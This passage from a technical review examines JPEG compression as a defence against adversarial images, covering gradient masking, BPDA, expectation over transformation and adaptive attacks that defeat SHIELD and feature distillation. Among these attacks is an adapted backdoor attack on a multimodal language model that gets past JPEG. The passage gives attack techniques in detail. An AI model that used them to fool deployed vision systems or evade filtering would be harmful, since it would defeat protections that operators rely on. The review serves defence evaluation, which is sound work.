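Stronger compression removes more of a large perturbation. In Das and colleagues' experiments, lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 20 raised accuracy on FGSM images by 11.8 points and reduced accuracy on clean images by 7.2 points. If every attack were of this kind, quality 20 would give higher overall accuracy only when more than 38% of incoming images were adversarial. A defender who cares more about errors on adversarial images than errors on clean ones might still prefer quality 20 when the share is lower.

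The stronger setting has no advantage against minimal attacks, because quality 100 already removes the perturbation and further compression only damages the picture. Iterated FGSM was between the two cases. Accuracy rose from 52.5% at quality 100 to a peak of 62.5% at quality 30, then fell to 62.4% at quality 20, where the harm to the image had begun to outweigh the benefit. The 2017 experiments showed a similar turning point, which Das and colleagues attributed partly to compression artefacts. The artefacts did more damage to CIFAR-10 images, which contain only 16 luminance blocks each, than to the slightly larger traffic sign images.

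The results of Aydemir and colleagues show that compression achieves little when it is too mild for the perturbation. By the definition of PSNR, a target of 31 dB lets compression change pixel values by about 7 levels on average (root mean square), and 25 dB allows about 14. Completely removing an FGSM perturbation means changing almost every value by the full budget. At 31 dB this is impossible for budgets of 10/255 and 20/255, and accuracy rose by less than two points for each. At 25 dB compression can change values enough to remove a perturbation of 10/255 but not one of 20/255, and accuracy reached 45.7% for the first and only 31.7% for the second. Aydemir and colleagues similarly suggest that a fixed PSNR target makes the encoder keep some of the adversarial noise.

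Aydemir and colleagues were mainly interested in JPEG2000, a later format that applies a wavelet transform without first cutting the picture into 8 by 8 blocks. It can therefore compress more strongly without creating block edges. At the smallest file sizes their software could produce, JPEG2000 gave 63.4% accuracy on FGSM images with a budget of 5/255, and JPEG gave 47.5%. On iterated FGSM the figures were 51.1% and 22.9%. The JPEG2000 files were also smaller, at about 5 KB against 9 to 11.5 KB, so these results do not compare the formats at equal compression. At equal PSNR the formats were much closer. JPEG2000 did better in nine of 16 comparisons and tied in one, although the paper says that JPEG did better. It gives no accuracies for clean images, so how much these settings reduce accuracy on ordinary images is unknown.

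Recent tests on quite different systems show a similar dependence on quality. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models that act on camera images, in which an adversarial patch is placed in the robot's view. It measures attack success as the share of the robot's normal task successes that the patch eliminates. On two of the task collections, attack success was 75% to 100% at quality 75 and above. At roughly quality 50 to 60 and below, it fell to between 0% and 12% on three collections, while the robots without a patch still completed 71% to 100% of their tasks. *MissClick* (2026) tests models that find the right place to click in a screenshot. JPEG at quality 75 lowered clean accuracy from 84.2% to 79.3% for one model and from 88.3% to 87.5% for another, and the success rate of the targeted attack fell below 5% for both.

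### One step and many steps

Without a filter, iterated attacks reduce accuracy more than FGSM does, but JPEG restores more of the lost accuracy. With a budget of 4/255, the ResNet of Das and colleagues had 7.5% accuracy on iterated FGSM images and 18.4% on FGSM images. After compression, accuracy was higher on the iterated images at every quality, and at quality 50 it was 61.5% on those images and 50.5% on the FGSM images. The iterated perturbations were about a tenth smaller in L2 size, which may account for part of the difference.

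Kurakin and colleagues found the same order for image transformations in general, with FGSM images surviving best and images from the least-likely-class attack surviving worst. They also printed adversarial images on paper and photographed them with a phone. In a random sample with a budget of 16/255, 12.5% of the FGSM images no longer fooled the classifier after this, compared with 40.4% of the iterated ones and 72.2% of those aimed at the least likely class. They attribute this to iterated attacks finding subtler perturbations, with pixel values so closely adapted to one another that small changes disrupt them.

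Cruder perturbations have less effect for JPEG compression to remove. FGSM takes a single step with no check on whether it overshoots, and in Aydemir and colleagues' experiment the undefended network was even slightly more accurate with a budget of 20/255 (26.6%) than with 5/255 (22.1%). Taking many steps fits the perturbation more closely to the undefended classifier, which makes the attack stronger against that classifier but more dependent on the input arriving unchanged.

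The rule applies only when compression is strong enough to disturb even a delicate perturbation. When Aydemir and colleagues compressed images to 31 dB, accuracy under iterated FGSM with a budget of 15/255 was still only 3.1%, well below any of the single-step results at that setting. All of these attackers optimised for a classifier without the JPEG filter, so the pattern does not mean that iterated attacks are weak against JPEG.

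### JPEG compared with other filters

Shaham and colleagues compared JPEG with low-pass filtering, which suppresses fast-changing patterns across the whole image, two wavelet filters, and two forms of principal component analysis. They fitted the principal components to each image separately, treating its rows or small patches as the data. On Inception v3, JPEG lowered clean accuracy from 95.6% to 88.3%, low-pass filtering to 85.5%, and the principal-component filters to 79.6% and 73.0%. The wavelet filters lowered it least, to 90.1% and 91.1%.

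JPEG also did as well as or better than the other filters on most attacked images, although a wavelet filter and the patch-based principal-component filter did better against large FGSM perturbations. The accuracies under attack are plotted as curves, so the size of JPEG's lead is hard to state. Shaham and colleagues chose each filter's settings to give the best results against this kind of unaware attacker, so the comparison is fair between filters but probably overstates how well they all work.

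JPEG's accuracy lead over other simple filters disappears in the 2018 tests by Das and colleagues. Total variation denoising smooths an image by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels. At one setting, its accuracy was 69.1% on unaltered images, 62.4% on iterated FGSM and 53.6% on FGSM, compared with 70.1%, 62.5% and 53.5% for JPEG at quality 30. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood, came within about two points of JPEG at quality 40 on all three. JPEG was at least 14 times as fast as either alternative.

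This result suggests that JPEG works mainly by smoothing away fine detail. Under the hypothesis of Dziugaite and colleagues, JPEG works because it returns an image to the set of pictures that JPEG can produce. Filters with no connection to that set should then do noticeably worse, but they do not. The shuffled-noise control is also consistent with the smoothing explanation, since random noise adds fine detail instead of removing it.

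### Images made for another system

The filtered system f(g(x)) differs from the bare classifier that these attackers targeted, even if the weights are the same. The experiments therefore measure protection against images made for another system. This protection can be useful, for example when someone circulates adversarial images built against a popular downloadable model. In a 2017 competition, Das and colleagues entered a defence that combined three JPEG quality levels. It faced other people's attacks and came 16th out of more than 100 entries.

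A perturbation made for one network may fool another less well, which can make JPEG look more effective than it is. Shaham and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3 and tested them on its successor, Inception v4. Perturbations smaller than 8% of the image's L2 size caused only a modest loss of accuracy, and none of the filters helped against them. Above that size, JPEG helped against FGSM and iterated FGSM but not against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Das and colleagues tested Inception v4 with JPEG on FGSM images made for their ResNet. It classified 71.0% of them correctly, compared with 79.1% of unaltered images. They do not report its accuracy on the attacked images without JPEG, so the result does not show whether compression helped.

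Attackers can also make images that survive JPEG without planning for it. The attack in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise added, so the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel values. Its images withstood JPEG much better than those from ordinary attacks, even though it accounted only for noise. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) found that JPEG at quality 90 had little effect on perturbations designed to transfer between models that locate and outline objects.

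How much protection remains also depends on what else the attacker knows. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the attacker knows the design of the network but not its weights or that a defence exists. The attackers in the table above were stronger in that they had the weights of the exact network under test. Guo and colleagues gave the attacker more still, a network trained on compressed images, but did not reveal the filter. They concluded that JPEG was a weak defence even then.

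## JPEG against attackers who know about it

An attacker who knows that a system compresses its inputs needs a perturbation that fools f(g(x)), where g is JPEG compression followed by decompression. The obvious method is to run PGD on f(g(x)) instead of f(x). This fails completely with ordinary JPEG, regardless of how well JPEG removes perturbations.

### Why the obvious attack fails

Backpropagation finds the gradient of f(g(x)) by multiplying the rates of change of all the operations between the pixels and the loss. Most of JPEG causes no difficulty, because colour conversion, averaging, the DCT and division by the step sizes are linear and so have constant rates of change. But rounding has a rate of change of zero everywhere except halfway between whole numbers, where the output jumps and the rate of change is undefined. For example, if a coefficient divided by its step is 2.10, raising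 it to 2.11 makes no difference, because both numbers round to 2. Every route from a pixel to the classifier passes through rounding, so the product is zero for every pixel.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, which is zero when the gradient is zero, so neither attack moves from its starting point. An evaluator who trusted the result would report that accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy at every perturbation budget.

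The adversarial images still exist. For example, a one-level increase in every pixel of a block passes through JPEG at quality 75 intact, but the gradient does not show this. A gradient measures the effect of infinitely small changes, while the output of rounding changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

This is gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues call the kind that JPEG causes "shattered gradients". They distinguish it from the masking that arises when a defence is random, or when a very long computation makes gradients vanish or explode. They also list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious:

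- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attacker without access to the defence does better than one with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success, or an unlimited budget does not bring it to 100%.

The obvious attack on JPEG, differentiating through it, is weaker than an attack that ignores JPEG. In Shin and Song's experiments, FGSM images computed without any knowledge of JPEG reduced accuracy at quality 75 from 66.3% to 36.8% with a budget of 1/255. An attacker with full knowledge who differentiated through real JPEG would have left accuracy at 66.3%.

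### Replacing the rounding function

Evaluators get around the problem by computing gradients for a function that resembles JPEG but has useful rates of change. Shin and Song (2017) replaced only the rounding. Writing x for a coefficient divided by its step, and ⌊x⌉ for the nearest whole number, they used:

⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³

The replacement differs from true rounding by r³, where r = x − ⌊x⌉. Since r lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the difference is never more than 0.125 in size. The replacement's slope is 3r², which is zero only at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 at the rounding boundaries. It still jumps at each boundary, from 0.125 above one whole number to 0.125 below the next.

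The formula gives the most weight to coefficients close to a rounding boundary. With a step of 8, a coefficient of 16.75 is close to 16, a multiple of the step, and has a slope of only 0.03. A coefficient of 19.9 is just below the boundary at 20 and has a slope of 0.71. This weighting helps an attacker because raising the second coefficient by 0.2 changes its decoded value from 16 to 24.

*JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024), which is about training classifiers rather than attacking them, describes another replacement for rounding: adding uniform random noise as wide as the step. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) mentions a Fourier-series approximation as an alternative to Shin and Song's cubic formula.

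### Using the real filter forwards and a stand-in backwards

Shin and Song computed their perturbations entirely on the approximate version of JPEG. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real filter to compute the classifier's output and the approximation only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using an approximation for both the output and the gradient was many times less effective than BPDA against one other defence and did not work at all against another.

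The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Because g(x) ≈ x, the filter's rate of change is roughly 1. The attacker compresses the current image x̂, computes the gradient of the bare classifier at the compressed image, and applies it to the uncompressed one:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), this crude approximation is often effective against filters meant to remove noise.

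The striped pattern with u = 4 and v = 0 shows how the method can work even though the identity function contains no information about JPEG's steps. At quality 50, JPEG's step for this pattern is 24. Suppose the block is flat and the classifier's gradient points towards adding the stripes. If each PGD update moves every pixel by half a level, the coefficient rises by 4 each time. After two updates it is 8, which still rounds to zero, so the compressed block is unchanged. If nothing else in the image has changed, the gradient is also the same, and PGD moves the pixels in the same direction again. After four updates the coefficient is 16, which is past the rounding boundary at 12, so it rounds up to 24. The stripes in the compressed image now change each pixel by three levels, although the attacker has changed each pixel by only two.

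With a budget of 1/255, the coefficient could have reached only 8, and the attacker would have used the budget on stripes that JPEG erases. The identity approximation does not account for this erasure. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step is inexact.

They used the identity to bypass two of the five filters tested by Guo and colleagues, JPEG and one that reduces the number of levels for each pixel value. The other three filters are random, so they averaged gradients over many random draws. Their main result, 100% success at producing a chosen wrong label and 0% accuracy, is for the strongest of the five filters, and they give no separate figure for JPEG. The perturbation's size is also unclear, because they report a root-mean-square change of 0.05 (13 levels) in the text but 0.005 (1.3 levels) in the results table. The smaller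 figure fits better with the other measure they report, 1% of the image's own L2 size.

When computing gradients, an attacker can also treat only the rounding as the identity and keep JPEG's other operations. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which aims to stop people from making deepfakes out of personal photographs, does this to move the perturbation into the low and middle frequencies that compression preserves. The resulting gradient differs little from the one obtained by treating all of JPEG as the identity. Without rounding, the DCT cancels with its inverse and dividing by the steps cancels with multiplying by them, so only the colour averaging is left. Most of the information about which frequencies survive must therefore come from running real JPEG in the forward pass.

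A more elaborate stand-in for the filter is a neural network trained on pairs of images to predict the compressed image from the original. Unlike the identity, the network can learn that JPEG suppresses fine detail more than broad patterns, and its gradients reflect this.

### Random filters and unknown settings

These methods assume a fixed filter. If the defender picks a transformation t at random for each image, a perturbation suited to one choice may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation, EOT, therefore maximises the average result over the distribution T from which t comes. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

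∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

In practice, the attacker draws several transformations at each step, computes a gradient for each, and averages the gradients. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make adversarial objects that work from many viewpoints, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier usually labelled as a rifle. They also tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs under random rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of the transformed views and the correct label in 0.9%. A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

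JPEG at a fixed quality always gives the same output for the same image, so an attacker who knows the quality does not need EOT. If the attacker does not know the quality, they can compensate by averaging over plausible values.

Shin and Song did something similar with a small set of qualities. They computed the loss Lᵢ and its gradient for four versions of the system, with no JPEG and with JPEG at qualities 75, 50 and 25, and combined the gradients with these weights:

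wᵢ = 1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

A version with a high loss gets a low weight, because the perturbation already fools the classifier on it. If three versions have a loss of 1 and the fourth has a loss of 4, the first three get a weight of 0.96 each and the fourth gets 0.13. EOT would weight all four equally. Shin and Song's rule keeps the attack from improving further on an easy setting while it still fails on a hard one.

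### Shin and Song's results

Shin and Song computed their attacks on an approximation of JPEG and tested them on TensorFlow's real JPEG encoder. They used the same network and 1,000 images as in their tests of clean accuracy. All the attacks used iterated FGSM with ten steps. The table shows the percentage of targeted attacks that produced the chosen wrong label.

| Budget | Perturbation computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
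|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/255 | no JPEG | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| | quality 25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
| | all four versions | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| 9/255 | no JPEG | 98.3 | 25.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| | quality 75 | 72.3 | 94.6 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| | all four versions | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 82.9 |

Against JPEG at quality 25, the attack's success rate at a budget of 7/255 rose from 0.1% to 69.1% when the attacker allowed for several quality settings. Shin and Song correctly describe this as a 691-fold increase, but the 0.1% baseline is only one image out of 1,000. For the 9/255 attack on quality 25, they report 89.2% in their text but 82.9% in their table. This report uses the table's figure.

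Perturbations computed for one JPEG quality often failed at others. The one made for quality 75 succeeded on 94.6% of images at that setting but only 6.0% at quality 50. The combined attack avoided this problem, and at 7/255 it did slightly better at quality 25 than the attack made for that quality alone. Ten steps were probably too few for the quality-25 attack to find the best perturbation, since it should do at least as well as the combined attack at its own setting.

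The untargeted attacks show more about how an adaptive perturbation gets past JPEG. This table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Budget | Perturbation computed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| 1/255 | no JPEG | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| | quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
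| | all four versions | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| 3/255 | no JPEG | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| | quality 50 | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| | all four versions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

With a budget of 1/255, the attack made for quality 25 reduced accuracy at that quality from 60.2% to 12.9%. At quality 25, rounding always removes a perturbation of this size from coefficients that start at zero. The attack must therefore work through coefficients that start away from zero and close to a rounding boundary, where a small change shifts the decoded value by 20 or more.

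Without JPEG, the same perturbed images lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 70.7% to 62.2%, which supports this explanation. Most of the harm appears after compression, when rounding enlarges the perturbation. An attacker unaware of the compression crosses rounding boundaries by chance, in directions that have little to do with the attacker's goal. An adaptive attacker can choose which boundaries to cross. Coarse rounding protects the flat parts of an image, but it also makes each of these chosen crossings more damaging.

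### The 2025 tests by Räber and colleagues

Shin and Song's attacks took only ten steps and used only one kind of stand-in. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (*Keep It Real*, 2025) tested JPEG and several learned codecs, which are compression systems built from neural networks, against a wider set of attacks. These attacks were untargeted and altered ImageNet validation images within L∞ budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The main classifier was a ResNet-50 with newer weights than Shin and Song's, and they repeated the tests on a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

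They compared five attacks on JPEG:

- PGD on the bare classifier, by an attacker unaware of the filter.
- PGD through Shin and Song's differentiable version of JPEG.
- BPDA with the identity as stand-in.
- BPDA with a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another of the same size. They trained it to imitate the codec on both clean and noisy images.
- An attack that ignores the classifier and tries to make the compressed image differ as much as possible from its input.

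The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy with JPEG in per cent. On unaltered images it was 70.3%.

| Attack | Steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware PGD | 10 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 49.5 |
| PGD through differentiable JPEG | 10 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| BPDA, identity | 10 | 18.7 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| BPDA, U-Net | 100 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Maximum distortion | 20 | 68.7 | 64.8 | 53.0 |

With JPEG, the classifier lost less than five percentage points of accuracy at 4/255 when the attacker was unaware of the defence. All three attacks that targeted the classifier through an approximation of JPEG removed most of its accuracy. Even approximating JPEG by the identity function, which contains no details of the codec, reduced accuracy to 18.7%. The transformer did no better. Its accuracy with JPEG fell from 74.8% on unaltered images to 0.9% at 4/255 and 0.04% at 8/255 under the best attack.

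Maximising the distortion achieved very little. Evidently, an attacker has to choose changes that affect the label, since a large change to the compressed image is not enough to fool the classifier.

The U-Net attack left the least accuracy in this table, but it also took ten times as many steps as the other two attacks on the classifier through JPEG, so the comparison does not show that a trained stand-in gives better gradients. In a further test on 5,000 images, Räber and colleagues ran PGD through differentiable JPEG for 400 steps, which left 1.4% accuracy at 2/255, 0.3% at 4/255 and 0.02%, or one image, at 8/255. Most of the 8.7% accuracy that remained after ten steps at 4/255 was therefore due to stopping the attack too early.

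In these tests, JPEG gave almost no protection at budgets of 4/255 and above. Some of the learned codecs kept more accuracy, but they also lost most of it at the larger budgets.

### Compressing fifty times

Later tests on JPEG by Räber and colleagues show how gradient masking had led them to claim in earlier work that compressing an image repeatedly strengthens the defence. They compressed each image 50 times before classification and attacked with PGD at 8/255, varying how many of the compressions the attacker computed gradients through.

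| Compressions in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| 50 | 67.9 |
| 25 | 65.7 |
| 10 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 43.6 |
| 1 | 7.1 |

Clean accuracy was 69.9%. An attacker who modelled the defence exactly barely reduced it, while one who modelled only a single compression nearly always succeeded. A system that compressed images only once kept 5.5% accuracy under the matching attack, so the other 49 compressions added less than two percentage points.

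The cubic formula may explain why the gradient deteriorates. After one compression, the coefficients are close to whole multiples of their steps. A remainder of r becomes r³, so the slope at the second compression is 3r⁶, which is at most 0.05. At the third, the slope is at most about 0.00001. Colour conversion and the clipping of pixel values disturb this pattern, but the gradient still shrinks rapidly, and what remains comes from a few unrepresentative coefficients.

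Räber and colleagues computed perturbations through 25 compressions and then gave the images to the classifier without any defence. Its accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 78.9%, although PGD with a budget of 8/255 normally defeats an undefended classifier almost completely. This is the clearest evidence that the gradients were useless, whatever system received the images.

### Adaptive attacks on other systems

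Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested JPEG against an attack with a budget of 32/255 on a language model that also accepts images. Compression at qualities 75, 50 and 30 reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but a version of the attack adapted to JPEG succeeded 93.0%, 88.5% and 82.5% of the time, respectively.

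JPEG has held up better elsewhere. For the robot-control models in *DRIFT*, compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, and including JPEG in the PGD loop raised it only to 28.7%. That attack places a patch in the image, which is a different task from spreading a faint perturbation over all of it. *Control Your View* (2026) describes attacks that make a learned codec reconstruct a completely different picture. Applying JPEG at quality 90 before the codec stopped them. Adding a differentiable JPEG to the attack overcame the defence for one codec, with some loss of quality, but failed for two others.

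These cases show that attacks that allow for JPEG do not succeed on every task. They are weaker evidence for the defence than the ResNet results are against it. As Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack shows that a defence fails, whereas an unsuccessful attack may only need more steps or a better stand-in. In tests by Räber and colleagues, increasing the number of steps from ten to 400 made a large difference.

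### What the attacker has to know

To compute a perturbation for f(g(x)), the attacker needs to know how the system processes images before classifying them. The most obvious unknown is the JPEG quality. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) objects that Shin and Song's method requires the quality, which attackers cannot obtain in practice. It proposes perturbations with less high-frequency content, which lose less in compression at any quality setting. Attackers can also try to estimate the quality. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks* estimates it from data for sites that compress uploaded pictures, and finds that the choice of quality largely determines how well its imitation of a site's processing matches the real site.

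Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a security evaluation must assume that the attacker knows the codec. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticises the tests of an earlier defence for failing to do so.

Resizing matters because JPEG works on a fixed grid of blocks. Shin and Song computed their perturbations on images they had already resized, so their attacker and the filter used the same grid. If the system resizes the picture after the attacker has altered it, the perturbation falls differently on the blocks and its frequencies change. An attacker can use EOT to average over possible sizes and positions, but results so far are mixed. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that EOT images with a budget of 4/255 stayed adversarial under every filter tested except cropping and rescaling. But Athalye and colleagues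 had already defeated random cropping and rescaling with EOT in 2018, so the exception is probably a limit of the 2021 attack.

JPEG compression can only affect perturbations that are already in the image when it runs. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) considers an attacker who alters the image after compression. The altered image goes directly to the classifier, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through JPEG or an approximation of its rounding.

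If the attacker guesses the quality wrongly, much of the protection seen against unaware attackers returns. In Shin and Song's tests at 3/255, the perturbation made for quality 50 left 45.9% accuracy at quality 25, while the perturbation that ignored JPEG left 44.2%. At 1/255, the perturbation made for quality 25 left 51.8% at quality 75, while the one that ignored JPEG was much more effective, leaving 34.6%. An attacker who is unsure of the quality does better to combine several qualities in one attack. At 1/255 the combined attack was weaker than the one made for quality 25, leaving 27.9% accuracy at that quality rather than 12.9%. At 3/255 it left 4.6% at quality 50, only four points more than the specialised attack. Shin and Song tested the combined attack only at the qualities they had used to compute it, so their results don't show how well it works at other qualities, such as 60 or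 10, or against a defender who picks the quality at random.

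## Modified and learned codecs in place of plain JPEG

Researchers have tried to improve the JPEG defence by randomising the compression, changing its quantisation step sizes, restoring the image afterwards, or replacing JPEG with a neural-network codec. Most of these changes recovered more accuracy than plain JPEG when the attacker was unaware of them. Results against adaptive attackers are much worse, and some of the better ones come from tests that used weak attacks.

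### Retraining on compressed images

Strong JPEG compression lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. In their 2017 experiments, Das and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by retraining the classifier on JPEG images, which they called vaccination. They trained nine networks, one for each quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of ten, and saved time by starting each from the previous network's weights. Each network then labelled the image at all nine qualities, and the system chose the most common of the 81 labels.

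On CIFAR-10, this vote raised accuracy from 29.0% to 79.6% on FGSM images and from 27.4% to 82.7% on DeepFool images. On traffic signs, it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 73.4% for FGSM and from 68.2% to 91.7% for DeepFool. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly on both datasets.

The attacker in these tests computed the perturbations on the original network alone. Das and colleagues also attacked the retrained networks one at a time and found that most of the others kept their accuracy. They did not attack all nine together, which an informed attacker would do. They suggested that the defender could switch to a different set of JPEG qualities if an attacker learned of the scheme. But the attacker can include many qualities in one attack, as Shin and Song did with three later that year.

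### A random quality for every block

SHIELD, which Das and colleagues published in 2018, makes the compression unpredictable. It compresses the image at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, then builds a new image by taking each 8 by 8 block at random from one of the four versions. Four networks, one retrained for each quality, classify the result by vote. A 299 by 299 pixel image has 1,444 blocks, counting the partial ones at the edges, so there are about 10⁸⁶⁹ possible combinations. The designers expected the coarsely compressed blocks to lose more of the perturbation while the others kept the picture recognisable.

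On the ImageNet validation images, SHIELD had an accuracy of 65.6% under iterated FGSM and 59.3% under FGSM, both with a budget of 4/255. The best plain JPEG settings reached 62.5% and 55.8%. SHIELD's accuracy on unaltered images was 72.1%, also higher than that of JPEG at either of those settings. But it did worse against DeepFool than plain JPEG at quality 100 did. Adding more networks made little difference, as a version with eight networks and 64 votes reached 60.1% on the FGSM images.

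The attacker in these tests knew neither the filter nor the retrained weights. Das and colleagues mentioned both BPDA and Shin and Song's attack but left open whether either would work against SHIELD.

### Attacking SHIELD with full knowledge

Cornelius and colleagues, who include five of SHIELD's eight designers, ran that test in 2019. They had to get usable gradients through three parts of the system. For JPEG's rounding they used Shin and Song's approximation. A majority vote also has no useful gradient, so they averaged the networks' logits instead. They handled the random blocks by compressing the whole image at each of the four qualities and averaging again. Writing f_M for the logits of network M, the attack used:

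(1/16) · Σ_M Σ_q f_M(JPEG_q(x))

The sum has 16 terms, one for each pairing of a network with a quality level. The attack does not simulate the random mix of block qualities. A perturbation that works at all four uniform qualities usually works on a mixture of them too, so the enormous number of possible mixtures gave the defender little protection.

Cornelius and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack aimed for the label that the system considered least likely. They repeated the experiment with attackers who knew less:

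| What the attacker has | Accuracy, % | Attacks producing the chosen label, % |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3 | – |
| The network design only | 38.1 | 0 |
| The defence and its settings, with substitute networks | 21.4 | 0 |
| The defence and the weights of one of the four networks | 20.3 | plotted only |
| Everything | 1.7 | 64.3 |

Keeping the weights secret therefore prevented the attacker from choosing the label, but not from causing errors on most images. Cornelius and colleagues tested only a large perturbation budget, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy SHIELD would keep at 4/255.

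Cornelius and colleagues also tried to improve SHIELD. Its four networks all started from the same pretrained weights and remained similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between their weights (a value of 1 would mean that the weights pointed in the same direction). Training each network from scratch lowered the similarity to 0.42 and reduced the success rate of targeted attacks, which aim for a label chosen by the attacker, from 64.3% to 48.9%. They accurately describe this as greater robustness to targeted attacks, but the system still labelled only 2.2% of attacked images correctly, almost the same share as before.

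Cornelius also found a flaw in the original evaluation. SHIELD's published code cropped each image to its centre before classification, and the attacks had not allowed for this. When he disabled the crop, adversarial images that had failed against the published code worked again. He and his colleagues concluded that the crop contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness. A fixed crop is easy to include in an attack, because gradients pass through it to the pixels that remain. Cornelius and his colleagues do not say whether the crop also affected the plain-JPEG results in the 2018 paper, so those may be too high as well.

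### Step sizes chosen for the network

Liu and colleagues kept the compression predictable but redesigned the step table to suit the network instead of human vision. They measured how much each of the 64 DCT coefficients varies across ordinary images and assumed that the most variable ones matter most to the network. They reasoned that a network's sensitivity to a cosine pattern is proportional to the pattern's coefficient.

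Feature distillation uses a quantization step of 20 for the 15 most variable coefficients and 30 for the other 49. These steps are coarser than those in the usual luminance table at quality 50 for most slowly varying patterns, and much finer for the fastest-varying ones.

Liu and colleagues proposed a two-pass version. The camera compresses the picture with the new table before an attacker can alter it, and the system compresses it again before classification. The first pass places the clean coefficients on multiples of the step, where rounding works best. With MobileNet and 100 images for each of six attacks designed without accounting for the filter, average accuracy was 3.5% with no filter, 21% with JPEG at quality 90, 56% with one pass and 91% with two. Accuracy on clean images fell from 69.5% to 68.5%.

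The two-pass version assumes that the defender controls the camera. Its guarantee also covers only small perturbations. A quantization step of 30 removes every change of up to 1.9/255 per pixel, and a step of 20 removes every change of up to 1.25/255. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can brighten every pixel in a block by four levels, which raises the flat pattern's coefficient by 32. Rounding changes this increase to 30 with a step of 30 and to 40 with a step of 20, but doesn't remove it.

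Against BPDA, Liu and colleagues tested only the one-pass version, using Inception v3:

| Filter | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under BPDA, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 74 | 0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 68 | 34 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61 | 45 |
| Feature distillation | 77 | 10 |
| Feature distillation, steps doubled | 76 | 42 |
| Feature distillation, steps tripled | 74 | 60 |

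In their summary, they claim about 60% accuracy under BPDA with a loss of about one point on clean images, but no row of the table shows both. Reaching 60% required tripled steps, which lowered clean accuracy by four points. The version that lost one point was only 10% accurate under BPDA.

The strength of the attack is also unclear. Liu and colleagues ran BPDA for 100 iterations but do not state the perturbation budget, so the 60% figure has no definite meaning. They say they attacked only images the network had already labelled correctly. If that applies here, 60% corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 47% over all images.

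The plain-JPEG rows suggest that the attack was fairly weak. JPEG at quality 10 kept 45% accuracy in this test. Shin and Song's combined attack reduced accuracy at quality 25 to 10.6%, with a perturbation budget of only 3/255 and ten iterations, though the networks and qualities differ, so this is not a direct comparison. The released BPDA code that Liu and colleagues used treats JPEG as the identity function, and such an attack wastes more of its budget as the quantisation steps get coarser. An approximation that accounts for quantisation would probably lower the 60%. Liu and colleagues concede that their method is not completely immune to BPDA, but say they know of no published defence that is.

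Feature distillation appears to preserve clean accuracy better than ordinary JPEG for a given level of protection. In the same test, doubling its steps gave about the same accuracy under attack as JPEG at quality 10, but accuracy on unaltered images was 15 points higher.

### Compressing the image and then restoring it

A defender could also compress an image strongly and then remove the artefacts. Ferrari, Becattini and colleagues, in *(Compress and Restore)N* (2022), compress the image at a random JPEG quality and pass the result to a neural network that restores it. They trained a separate restoration network for each quality. The system can repeat the cycle several times, and it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

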